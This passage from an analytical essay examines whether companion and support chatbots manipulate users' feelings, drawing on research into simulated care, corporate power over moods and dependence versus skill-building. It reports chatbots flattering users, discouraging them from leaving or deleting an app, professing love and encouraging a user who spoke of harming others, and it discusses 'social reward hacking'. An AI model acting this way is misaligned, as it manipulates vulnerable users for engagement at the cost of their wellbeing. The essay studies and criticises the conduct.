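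A simpler approach is to ignore intention and call an influence manipulative because of its effect on her. The plea affects her in the same way whether or not anyone planned it. But then a sad song on the radio that leads her to text an old boyfriend might also count. Some philosophers compromise and speak of "manipulation-like" influence. The incentive seems the most useful of these ideas for deciding what to change in a product, because engineers can alter it. It is less useful for deciding whom to blame, and Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems no matter how unpredictably those systems behave.

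### Simulated care

In February 2023 *The New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him that he didn't love his wife. It added a kissing emoji. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz responded the next month in *Nature* with *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*. She argued that people react instinctively to anything that looks like a face, and that a chatbot that appears to have emotions could use their empathy to lead them into harmful mistakes or shame them into buying things. People manipulate each other too, but we can usually guess at their motives and hold them accountable, which we can't do with a chatbot. She called AI systems "doubly deceptive", because a chatbot that sends a crying-with-laughter emoji is not laughing and cannot laugh. She wanted companies to keep emotive language out of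 chatbots and make them noticeably different from humans.

Her point about accountability is good, although we can at least try to hold the company to account. The psychological evidence is thinner. She cites a study in which people paid more for tea and coffee on an honour system when a photo of eyes was nearby, but that is about feeling watched, not feeling loved or comforted. Her rule would also remove the sympathy that helped the woman on the first evening.

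Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, tried ten prompts on each of six leading chatbots and found warm, affirming language across them. In one exchange, a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a user who talked about harming others. Bhat and Long call simulated care "affective misinformation", meaning a mismatch between how users emotionally interpret a chatbot's cues and what the system can do. It misleads people by making them feel understood, even if every factual statement is correct.

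Users know they are talking to a machine, but Bhat and Long argue that this doesn't stop them from feeling understood. They cite research in which middle school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. They are probably right about the feeling, but it doesn't show that anyone was misinformed. On their own account, misinformation occurs when a chatbot seems to understand and the user lacks "emotional truth", which they define as a sustained recognition that the system doesn't feel or understand. If the woman has that recognition, nobody has misinformed her, however much the replies comfort her. Her recognition may lapse at midnight, but Bhat and Long examined chatbots and not their users, so they can't say how often this happens. They also treat the gradual appearance of a reply as a pretence of thinking, which is a weak example because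 language models produce text piece by piece and many products show the pieces as they arrive.

Still, the fact that users know they are talking to a machine does not refute every charge of manipulation. The woman can know that she is talking to a program without knowing that the company left in the plea to stay because it had kept other people talking.

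## The case that it is power over a population's feelings

Suppose the company drops the plea to stay, and every reply the woman gets is honest, kind and sensible. Somebody at the company still decided how warm the chatbot should be, how readily it takes her side and how soon it suggests ringing her sister. The same decisions apply to everyone else who quarrelled with a relative that night. On this view, the main wrong is that a few companies can influence how millions of people feel, which would be wrong even if no single conversation were manipulative.

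### Rules about what to feel

Sociologists studied how societies shape feelings long before chatbots existed. In *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure*, Hochschild (1979) argued that people generally feel sad at funerals and happy at weddings because they work at it. She quotes a bride who broke down on her way up the aisle and told herself to be happy. The bride was trying to obey a feeling rule, a shared and mostly unspoken guideline about which feeling suits a situation, how strong it should be and how long it should last. We notice these rules when someone enforces them, for instance by telling a friend that she shouldn't feel so guilty.

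Hochschild also saw that people fight over these rules. Someone who loses a job can see it as the employer's abuse or as a personal failure, and only the first view makes anger at the company legitimate. She argued that elites, and social groups in general, compete to get their own rules accepted. A chatbot's replies are full of such rules, including "you have every right to be angry" and "sisters fall out, it needn't mean much." Unlike a family's rules, which apply only within that family, a chatbot's defaults apply to every quarrel its users bring to it.

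The historian William Reddy, in the conclusion of *The Navigation of Feeling* (online edition, 2009), added a way to judge such rules. He calls a society's approved emotions, and the rituals and phrases that teach them, an emotional regime. The phrases matter because saying "I am angry" can change the feeling as well as report it. He concluded from studying the French Revolution and its aftermath that some regimes are tolerable because they leave people some "emotional liberty", even when they expect people to hide their departures from the rules. Others promise to liberate everyone but need such rigid control of feeling that they collapse. Chatbots look fairly mild by this standard, since nobody punishes the woman for ignoring one.

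The phrase "emotional governance" began as a recommendation to political leaders. *Emotional Governance*, a paper Richards wrote for a 2006 conference, urged them to pay "deliberate and sophisticated attention to the emotional dynamics of the public". He thought that governments dealing with terrorism and immigration needed to do more of this, and he blamed political journalism for how badly it was going. If he is right, attending to a population's feelings can be part of governing well. But chatbot users can't remove a company's board the way voters can remove the leaders Richards was addressing.

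### Systems that adjust themselves

In the original sense, a nudge changes what people predictably do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their incentives. Putting the salad in front of the lasagne is a nudge. In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) pointed out that software can nudge people continuously. A speed hump slows every driver, including ambulance drivers, whereas Google Maps works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice. She called this kind of guidance a hypernudge and described three feedback loops: the system adjusts a person's options in response to what they do, sends data back to the designer, who can reuse it elsewhere, and adjusts everybody's options in response to trends across the population. She added that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

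Chatbots can have versions of all these loops, so Yeung's account explains how one company can influence a population while fitting that influence to each person. But she was writing about choices, such as which link to click or which road to take, where a hypernudge steers people towards the option its designer prefers. When the woman types at midnight, the only such option may be to stay in the conversation, so the idea fits a plea to stay better than it fits a generally warm tone.

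In *Emotional AI* (2018), Andrew McStay, a British scholar of digital media, examined systems that detect emotion from faces, voices and text and respond to it. He later asked what happens to privacy when such systems read people's moods without identifying anyone. A company could likewise alter the general mood of its users without knowing who any of them is. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* warns that even the possibility of detection could pressure people to restrict what they express.

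In *Mind Invasion*, the philosopher Jan Slaby (2016) questions whether "user" is the right word. He thinks philosophers of emotion have concentrated on people who know what they want to feel and pick up a tool for feeling it, such as a song or a handbag of mementos. His example is an intern at a large company. In her first days, everyone's enthusiasm and jokes seem strange to her, but a few years later, when she is showing a new intern around, they feel natural. Slaby calls this process "mind invasion" when it goes against what the person was like before and harms her in the long run. He also asks whether the people affected have enough say in how the place develops. *Mind invasion*, a later article, extends the idea to online life and the actions of nations.

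The woman began using the app as a tool. If after sixty evenings she describes her family the way the chatbot describes families, and finds nothing odd in that, she has become more like the intern. But Slaby's definition requires harm, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gradually made her happier in ways she never chose.

### A tiny effect on 689,003 people

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues from Cornell University published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Software classed posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time they loaded the feed. For others, the same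 happened to negative posts. Comparison groups had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random. Kramer and his colleagues then counted the positive and negative words in more than 3 million posts that these users wrote.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 of a standard deviation. The largest was a third of the 0.06 that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured for emotional health in their chatbot trial.

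The earlier calculation about the worst-off 5% works for any small effect. If everyone's feelings worsen by *d* standard deviations in a population of *N* people, the number who newly fall below the old cutoff is roughly

$$\text{extra people} \approx 0.103 \times d \times N$$

where 0.103 is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff. For the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, an effect of 0.02 would push about 1.4 million people below the line, and an effect of 0.001 about 72,000. Kramer and colleagues made a similar point about their smallest effect. At Facebook's size in early 2013, they wrote, it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day.

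The small effects of a single change to one system add up to a large total because they all push people's moods in the same direction. Millions of friends also affect millions of moods, but some cheer people up while others annoy them, so much of their effect cancels out.

However, the effects in this sum come from an experiment that measured words, not moods.

Someone surrounded by gloomy posts may write gloomily to fit in without feeling any worse, and a word counter treats "not happy" as positive. The calculation also assumes the effect lasts. An hour's conversation with a chatbot could affect someone far more than a few missing posts, or the effect could wear off by the next morning.

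People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words, and this result may matter more to a business than the others. Facebook ran the test partly to learn whether emotional posts are more engaging, and a company could act on the answer without caring about users' moods.

Nobody asked the 689,003 people in Facebook's experiment whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. After public protest, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern that people may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out, although Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the research rules in question. Yeung reports that Facebook's chief technology officer later admitted mishandling the study and announced a better internal review process, which left the company reviewing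 its own experiments. Banning such experiments wouldn't have given users an untouched feed, since Facebook's ranking software already selected which posts they saw.

### The argument from domination

Republican political philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) have an argument for why this power would be wrong even if a company used it only to cheer people up. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies their ideas to AI, uses Philip Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices open to the other. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because that depends on the master staying kind.

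Applied to chatbots, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company can change how its chatbot responds to millions of people, and so change what many of them feel.
2. It can do this whenever it likes, at little cost to itself.
3. The people affected have no effective way to contest the change.
4. Changing what people feel interferes with their choices.
5. A power to interfere in people's choices at will, which they can't contest, is objectionable even if its holder uses it kindly or never uses it.
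6. So the company's power over its users' feelings is objectionable, however kindly it is used.

Companies can certainly change the replies, as OpenAI did twice in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it for sycophancy. It is less certain how much people's feelings change in response, as the Facebook results show. The step from feelings to choices needs the most support, because a company that makes a million people slightly gloomier hasn't taken any option away from them. A defender can reply that feelings affect choices, and that the woman will decide whether to ring her sister in whatever mood the evening has left her. This reply is convincing for a quarrel but less so for a faint change in general mood.

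The argument would be too broad if it condemned every institution that shapes feelings. Broadcasters choose the music for sad news and reach millions. Churches teach people when to grieve and what to be ashamed of, and schools shape the feelings of children who aren't free to leave. In many democracies, though, viewers can complain to a regulator, and because they all saw the same programme, they can argue about it with each other. Churches vary a great deal. Slaby mentions an account in which churches changed their interiors and rituals to meet the demands of a new generation of worshippers, so worshippers can have some influence, but a person who leaves a strict church can lose most of her friends. Schools come closest to domination, and societies respond with inspectors, parents' meetings and elected officials rather than by asking teachers to have no effect on how children feel.

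So the objection is to unaccountable influence, and it would count against a dictator's television station much more than against an ordinary school. Marianna Capasso, who applies Pettit's theory to digital nudges, similarly argues that digital freedom requires both the absence of "alien control" over influence and democratic protection against such control, but not the absence of influence itself. Chatbot users are badly placed to provide that protection themselves, because each has a different conversation and few would notice a slight change of tone that affected everyone. A government can take some of this power from companies, as China has begun to do with its rules on human-like services, but then people need a way to contest how the government uses it.

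Cancelling a much-loved soap opera is a harder case. Viewers may be upset and have no say in the decision, but "domination" seems far too strong a word for it. Pettit's definition allows for degrees, so a defender can say that domination grows with how much of a person's life depends on what someone else controls. Some people depend on a chatbot far more than anyone depends on a soap opera.

### When the company changes the companion

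In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, blocked erotic role-play with its AI companions. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. People who regarded their Replikas as partners were rebuffed, and many described the change as a bereavement. The next month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

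OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. After an outcry it restored GPT-4o for paying users, as *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recounts, and in February 2026 it retired the model. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described a companion "being ripped out of my arms". In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed, model updates and loss made up 16.73% of discussions. Because these people joined such communities or volunteered to talk about their companions, their accounts show how bad the loss can be but not how common it is.

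The new models may not have been colder, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and rejected it. A republican would still object that users had no say, whether or not the change was good for them. But the claim that companies act with impunity needs qualifying, because users could make a change harder even though the company still decided. In August they made OpenAI partly reverse its decision, and in February they failed to stop it.

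*["Death" of a Chatbot]* 

is the title of a 2026 study of how people in companion communities cope with such endings. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought the change might be reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. This fits the idea that control matters as well as loss, although people who end a relationship have often stopped wanting it. The study found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending. Some users had made their own arrangements, and *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes one who copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters.

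A company should still be able to retire a model, or change one that harms some of its users. But the argument implies that users should get notice, reasons, a chance to object and a way to take their history elsewhere. Giving them a vote would be more awkward, because the model may have influenced how they vote. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

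### Who decides what a feeling means

Some researchers want to protect users with a right they call "affective sovereignty". Kim, who proposed it, defines it in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel* as the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim thinks privacy and transparency rules don't address the problem, because learning that a system has read you as anxious doesn't give you the power to correct it if you were only tired. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues for the same idea on the grounds that some aspects of an emotion can't be measured by anyone.

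Kim has also tried to make the right measurable. One score is the proportion of turns in which a system interprets the user's emotion before the user does. In computer simulations, safeguards cut this proportion from 32.4% to 14.1%, but no human users took part, and a planned study with 48 people had not yet happened. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim concedes that the score misses a more common behavior, in which a chatbot returns the user's own words in a neater and more confident form. In a Stanford study, 36.3% of chatbot messages did this. The woman might type, "It's not that she forgot, it's more, I don't know, she always forgets," and the chatbot might reply, "It isn't this one time that hurts, it's the pattern." That may be exactly what she meant, but she may also accept it without working out whether it is.

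A right to correct the chatbot would help her there. Final authority over what she feels is a stronger claim, since people sometimes misread themselves, and a friend who says "I think you're jealous" is sometimes right. That authority would also do little about domination. Even if the woman had the last word on what she feels tonight, the company could still change the chatbot tomorrow in a way that alters her feelings.

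### Can users go elsewhere?

Several companies sell chatbots, so a person who dislikes the tone of one can try another. For new users, who lose nothing by switching, this is a good reply to the charge of domination. It is weaker for someone whose chatbot holds two months of notes about her family. Competing chatbots may also end up with much the same tone, because companies train them on people's ratings and people tend to like similar things. No single company would then control the emotional tone, so the charge would be harder to support, but users would still have little choice.

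Users can also choose a personality or write their own instructions. Two people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* called AI companions "yes men" and said they got criticism only when they explicitly asked for it. Asking evidently worked, and by Reddy's standard that is real emotional liberty. That liberty does less for people who never change the default, and GPT-4o users lost the option they had chosen when the company removed it.

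The evidence that people's feelings are becoming more uniform is weak. Researchers would have to show that feelings vary less among chatbot users than they otherwise would. The Facebook experiment measured a shift in average word use over one week, not a change in how much feelings vary. Kim suspects that constant tidying narrows the range of what people feel, but acknowledges that there isn't yet a way to measure the tidying. The domination argument doesn't depend on uniformity, because a company could have the same power over people who all feel differently. Personalised replies might even make people's feelings differ more. If the sister also has a chatbot, and it takes her side, the same company could be making both women angrier with each other.

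## The case that what matters is the user's own capacity

A year after the quarrel, the woman might be quicker to ring her sister when they fall out, or she might open the app and not call her. Some researchers think this difference matters more than whether any one message manipulated her or who controlled the chatbot. They would judge emotional influence by how it changes a person's abilities and relationships over months. This makes judging harder, because two people could get identical replies and only one might be better off.

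### Wants that form inside the relationship

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call their version of this idea socioaffective alignment. In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what people want, but the woman's evenings with the chatbot may change what she wants. Socioaffective alignment therefore means fitting an AI system to human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. The evenings can also change her perceptions. After two months with a patient listener, she may find her sister a worse listener than before.

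How much a user likes a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is good for them, so Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues look for a more reliable standard in the psychological theory that everyone has three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. Competence is the experience of mastering something, and includes being able to change one's own behaviour and surroundings. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. Relatedness is the feeling of belonging and being connected to others.

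Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues attach a dilemma to each of three needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. For competence, the dilemma is whether a chatbot should give users what they want now or challenge them for the sake of their future selves. One option is "friction by design", which puts small obstacles in the way of asking for help so that people don't lose the ability to do without it. For autonomy, the dilemma is how a choice can be the user's own if the chatbot helped to shape the wants behind it. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. For relatedness, AI companionship can conflict with human bonds. A companion can meet some of the need to belong, but it could also leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict. Since loneliness often comes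 before a strong attachment to AI, someone who starts out lonely could come to rely on it more and more.

The needs are a sensible standard, but the theory describes competence as an experience, which can be misleading. A flattering chatbot could make the woman feel that she handles quarrels very well while she gets worse at them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that instant gratification may satisfy the need for competence only shallowly. Anyone using their standard therefore has to find out what people can do as well as how capable they feel.

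### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking, a familiar problem in AI safety, occurs when a system scores well in a way its makers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape what users want and perceive, so that it gains short-term reward at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation, a high rating or more personal information.

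Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues' examples include excessive flattery and attempts to stop people leaving. Replika chatbots have directly dissuaded users from deleting the app. The company's chief executive described something that is always there and never criticises you, and asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?" Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues also quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to, and who had never thought they could be "so easily emotionally hijacked." They worry most about cases in which neither the system nor the user intends this to happen, because there is no attacker to look out for.

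Training may encourage this because comfort shows up immediately in ratings and return visits. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes this point about companionship in general, and adds that current alignment methods are much less able to detect whether it supports healthy relationships in the long run. Social reward hacking is hard to detect for the same reason. A reply that keeps the woman talking until midnight counts as an instance only if it leaves her worse off later, and a transcript of that evening can't show whether it did.

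### Feelings with outside support

Nobody manages their feelings entirely alone. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger collect examples of people arranging their surroundings to change how they feel. People put on music for a workout, wear a soft sweater to feel safe, take Prozac, or call the friend who always makes them laugh. Colombetti and Krueger call these supports scaffolds. They ask how much a person trusts a scaffold to affect her feelings in a certain way, and how "entrenched" it is, meaning how much she and the scaffold have adapted to each other through use.

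Colombetti and Krueger quote a concert pianist who said that losing her piano would be her death, because she lives through it. Few people would want to wean her off it, but Colombetti and Krueger place addiction at the far end of the same scale of trust and say that the boundary is fuzzy. A scaffold can fit someone extremely well and still be bad for them. They also discuss an ethnography of gambling machines that adjust their payouts to each customer's style of play, in which one gambler said the machine felt "like it's an extension of me".

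Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, call a scaffold hostile if it undermines the interests of the person using it and furthers those of someone else who helped to set it up. The definition covers slot machines but not pianos. They argue that chatbot "friends" are hostile because users become addicted and lose social skills and motivation while companies profit. The claim that users are harmed in these ways needs evidence as well as a definition. Profit alone doesn't show harm, because companies would also profit from a chatbot that did people good.

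Feminist philosophers have made a similar point about choice. On accounts of relational autonomy, people learn to run their own lives from parents, friends and teachers, and continue to need others who take their judgement seriously. Some think relationships only help a person become autonomous, while others think autonomy partly consists in having the right relationships. On the second view, a woman whom everyone treats as incapable of deciding is less autonomous however well she reasons. On both views, a person can depend on others and still be autonomous, but the kind of dependence matters. If a chatbot would agree with anything a user typed, its agreement gives her no reason to trust her own judgement, even though it may seem to respect that judgement.

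### Skills that need practice

People get better at apologising by doing it, usually badly at first. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology can take such practice away. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green defines Vallor's idea of moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. In a quarrel, these skills might include hearing an unfair accusation without hanging up, or noticing that the other person is tired.

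In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) asked how care robots would affect the people who might otherwise do the caring. She argued that caring for someone is good for the carer too, so a robot could deprive carers of something valuable even if its patients were content. A robot could also help carers keep going. The first worry is acute with a chatbot because it never needs looking after, so the woman can talk about herself for sixty evenings without having to ask how the other party's day was.

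There is little evidence that any of this has happened. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI said they felt their abilities had withered, but people can be wrong about that. Chatbots could also strengthen people's abilities. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* notes that people use them to rehearse difficult conversations, and a shy person may get more practice that way than she ever had.

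### Building an ability or taking its place

Capacity-building support leaves a person better able to handle feelings and relationships without it. Substitution does the emotional work for her, or replaces the people who did it with her, so that her ability or her contact with others declines. Both changes are judged against how she would have been without the help. A lot of help does neither. A kind message may help her get to sleep and change nothing else, and that is fine. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, count preserving an already adequate ability as a success.

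Three tests help to tell capacity-building from substitution:

1. **Withdrawal.** Once the help has stopped, does she cope at least as well as if she had never had it?
2. **Carry-over.** Does she use what she practised with the chatbot when she deals with other people?
3. **Direction.** Does the help lead her towards other people or away from them?

Teachers give temporary support, called scaffolding, and remove it as the learner improves. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) explains that generative AI constantly adapts to the learner, which makes it hard to judge when and how to reduce the help. Favero (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, proposes the rule "scaffold, do not substitute" for education, and thinks it applies to any system that mediates human thinking. Some users want emotional support to work the same way. A young adult interviewed for *I Talked to an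 AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) imagined help that would gradually decrease until "you take the training wheels off."

The withdrawal test takes time, because missing something is different from being unable to cope without it. People who give up coffee are often irritable at first. If the woman lost her chatbot, a bad first week would mainly show that she had liked it. How she handled her next quarrel would be better evidence of whether she could cope without it.

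What people carry over from chatbots can be good or bad. One participant in the same interviews had learned "by heart" how a chatbot structured its suggestions, without copying the wording. But Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, say that habits formed with language models "do not stay on-screen". These could include expecting a listener who never interrupts. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report a related finding in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

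For direction, it isn't enough to count how often a chatbot recommends talking to a friend, since people can ignore a stock phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring where people take their troubles:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{N_{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{AI}} + N_{\text{alone}} + N_{\text{people}}}$$

Here each *N* is the number of times someone dealt with a difficult feeling using AI, alone, or with other people. Suppose the woman used to handle six upsets a month by herself and take four to friends. If she now takes seven to the chatbot, handles two herself and takes one to a friend, the AI share is 70%. If she instead still handles six herself and takes four to friends, but also talks to the chatbot about twenty worries that used to keep her awake, the share is 67%, although she has lost nothing. Wang and colleagues rightly say that the figure should be read alongside changes in ability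 and access to human support.

Researchers have rarely measured such changes. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of papers that included 60 on building or evaluating systems for emotional conversation. Of these, 57 aimed mainly at relief, and none measured users' abilities or followed users over time. Wang and colleagues read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed a few exceptions, but probably too few to change the overall result. They use the term "comfort trap" for the danger that a chatbot helps people in the moment but weakens their abilities over time.

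### Two replies to one message

Suppose the woman types the same words as before: "She hasn't rung. I suppose that's that." The chatbot might reply:

> Oh, that's so painful. After everything you did for her, you deserved a call. Please don't blame yourself. I've written her a message: "I'm hurt that I haven't heard from you. I'm ready to talk when you are." Send it if you like. And whatever she does, you'll always have me.

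Or it might reply:

> I'm sorry. Waiting for a call that doesn't come is miserable. Do you think it really is over, or does it just feel that way tonight? You fell out at the wedding too. Who got in touch first that time? If you'd like to write to her, you could draft a first line and we can look at how it might come across.

If she got replies like the first one every evening and the app then closed down, she would have to write the next message herself, with little practice. After weeks of replies like the second, she would probably have worked out how earlier quarrels ended, and could ask herself the same question. The second reply also has her think about how her words will sound to someone else, which is useful with colleagues too. She might still learn from the first reply, since its message is decent. On direction, the first reply offers her a way to contact her sister, but it also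 gives her a new grievance and promises company that requires no effort from her. The second turns her attention to how she and her sister made up before.

These predictions could be wrong. If she came back every night for the second chatbot's questions, it might do her reflecting for her. Timing also matters. Wang and colleagues say that acute stress calls for comfort, whereas repeated reassurance can keep depressive rumination going. So on the first evening, "I'm sorry" may be all she needs, and the questions can come later. If her sister has been cruel to her for years, a reply that encourages her to turn to others should direct her to people other than her sister.

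### Glasses and medication

Millions of people rely on glasses all their lives and nobody thinks it harms them, so an objection to relying on a chatbot has to explain the difference. The withdrawal test compares how people manage after losing the help with how they would manage if they had never had it. Glasses pass, because a short-sighted man who loses his glasses sees no worse than if he had never worn any. Long-term medication often passes for the same reason, though a drug would fail if stopping it left people worse off than if they had never started. Many people can also work and see their friends only because they take a drug.

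Calculators are a harder case for this view, because they have probably made many of us worse at long division and few of us mind. So losing an ability isn't always a harm, and anyone who objects to substitution has to say why the particular ability matters. One reason is that a calculator gives the same answer we would have worked out, whereas the woman has to make up with her sister herself, and even a perfect apology wouldn't really be hers if she sent it without reading it.

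Wang and colleagues accept that people can rely on AI and keep their autonomy. For decisions that involve a person's values, they set three conditions: she freely takes up the guidance, her own goals shape it, and she weighs it before acting. They score each condition 1 or 0 and multiply, so failing one makes the whole score 0. This scoring is crude, because people weigh advice more or less carefully, but it distinguishes a woman who rewrites the chatbot's draft from one who sends it unchanged.

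### People with nobody to ring

Advising someone to ring their sister doesn't help if they have no family and no friends nearby. *Can an AI Be Your Friend?* (Arnet, 2025) cites a World Health Organization report that one in six people experience loneliness and social isolation. For a housebound man who gets no visitors, a chatbot that offers only comfort may still make life better, and there are no visits for it to replace. Wang and colleagues accept that attempts to reconnect users with other people depend on whether those users have anyone they trust.

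But someone who has nobody to turn to this month may have people to turn to later. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who find a chatbot more comforting than they expected will turn to it again and to other people less, because human support is less predictable. If that is right, someone who starts using a chatbot because their friends are busy could stop checking when those friends are free. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes one woman who said her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

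*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) cites a political argument by Sparrow and Brown that AI companions hide the structural causes of isolation. A clear example would be a council that gave lonely pensioners chatbots and closed their day centre. That is a good reason to keep the day centre open, but not to deny a chatbot to someone who never had a day centre nearby.

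### Friends make us dependent too

Friendship involves dependence, and most of us would think less of a friendship without any. Colombetti and Krueger describe how old friends build up jokes and habits over years until each can count on the other's response. Anyone who lost such a friend would cope worse for a long time, possibly worse than if they had never met. Marriage can look even worse by these tests. A widower whose wife always rang the children, remembered birthdays and invited people round might not know how to do any of it, and might see hardly anyone after her death. He would fail the withdrawal test badly, but it would be absurd to conclude that his marriage was bad for him.

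The best reply is that failing a test reveals a drawback, which other goods can outweigh. His marriage gave him love and someone to love in return. Friends and spouses also have needs of their own, so we get practice at caring for them while they care for us, and we usually meet other people through them. A chatbot offers less to outweigh the drawback. But the tests apply to human relationships too. A friend who always takes the woman's side and sulks when she sees her sister does her the same kind of harm as a chatbot that does so.

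*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions complement human relationships, avoid neediness, and have ways for the relationship to end without undue distress. For example, it suggests that a companion could leave for a cheerful reason, such as exploring other activities or relationships, so that users feel less guilty. That might make parting easier, but the reason would be false, because the chatbot has no other activities or relationships to explore. A plain message that the service is ending, with an offer to help users find other support, would be more honest.

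### Who decides which abilities matter?

The woman asked for sympathy. If a company decides she would benefit from exercises in seeing her sister's point of view, it is using the same power over her feelings that worries republicans, even if the exercises work. The company might also be wrong about what she needs. Some people want to get better at handling conflict, while others have handled it all day at work and want a rest.

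Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues partly address this by saying that a chatbot should try to change people's behaviour only if they seek that change. Wang and colleagues would let users adjust the limits on their own reliance. On a quiet Sunday morning, a company could ask the woman how she wants the chatbot to respond at midnight, and let her change her mind later. Her Sunday answer is probably a better guide than what she wants during a bad night. After two months of evening conversations, though, the chatbot may have influenced that answer too.

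## Does continuous, personalised influence differ in kind from persuasion?

A friend who listened to the woman every evening for two months would also have changed what she wanted, so defenders of chatbots can fairly ask what is new. Critics tend to cite several properties together. It helps to separate them, because older forms of influence have some of them too.

| | Speech | Advertisement | Friend | Chatbot with memory |
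|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuity** | Usually one occasion | Many brief showings | Years, with gaps | Daily if she likes, at any hour |
| **Personal fit** | Fits an audience | Fits a group or a browsing history | Fits one person | Fits one person, using what she has typed |
| **Adaptation to response** | Slight, to the mood of the room | Between campaigns, using sales and clicks | From one sentence to the next | From one sentence to the next, and across all users when the company retrains the model |
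| **Privacy from outside scrutiny** | Public | Mostly public, less so if targeted | Private, but other people know the friend | Private from everyone except the company |
| **Asymmetry of knowledge and vulnerability** | The speaker knows little about each listener | The seller knows the product and something about the buyer | Each knows the other and can hurt the other | The company holds her secrets, and she knows little about how it trained the model |

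Personal fit and adaptation are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the other. A birthday card with your name on it fits you but doesn't adapt. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper about robots, point out that a machine can adapt without keeping a record of anybody, as when a robot turns to face whoever is speaking. A comedian similarly adapts to a room full of strangers.

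Chatbots differ from speeches and advertisements on nearly every row, so the more important comparison is with a close friend, who does about as well as a chatbot on the first three properties. But the woman's sister has probably met her friends, and can tell her if one of them is bad for her. Friends also have more to lose than the company behind the chatbot, which would lose one subscription if she left. They confide in her, they can be hurt, and they might miss her badly if she stopped calling.

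### One message or a continuing policy

Someone writing an advertisement takes readers as they are and looks for the message most likely to get a yes:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m} P(\text{yes} \mid m, u)$$

Here *m* is a message, *u* is what the writer knows about the reader, and "arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value. Knowing more about the reader improves the choice of message, but the reader stays the same throughout the calculation.

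Engineers describe a continuing conversation differently. They look for a policy, which is a rule for picking a reply in any situation that might come up. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on software agents that deal with users over many turns, uses the standard objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

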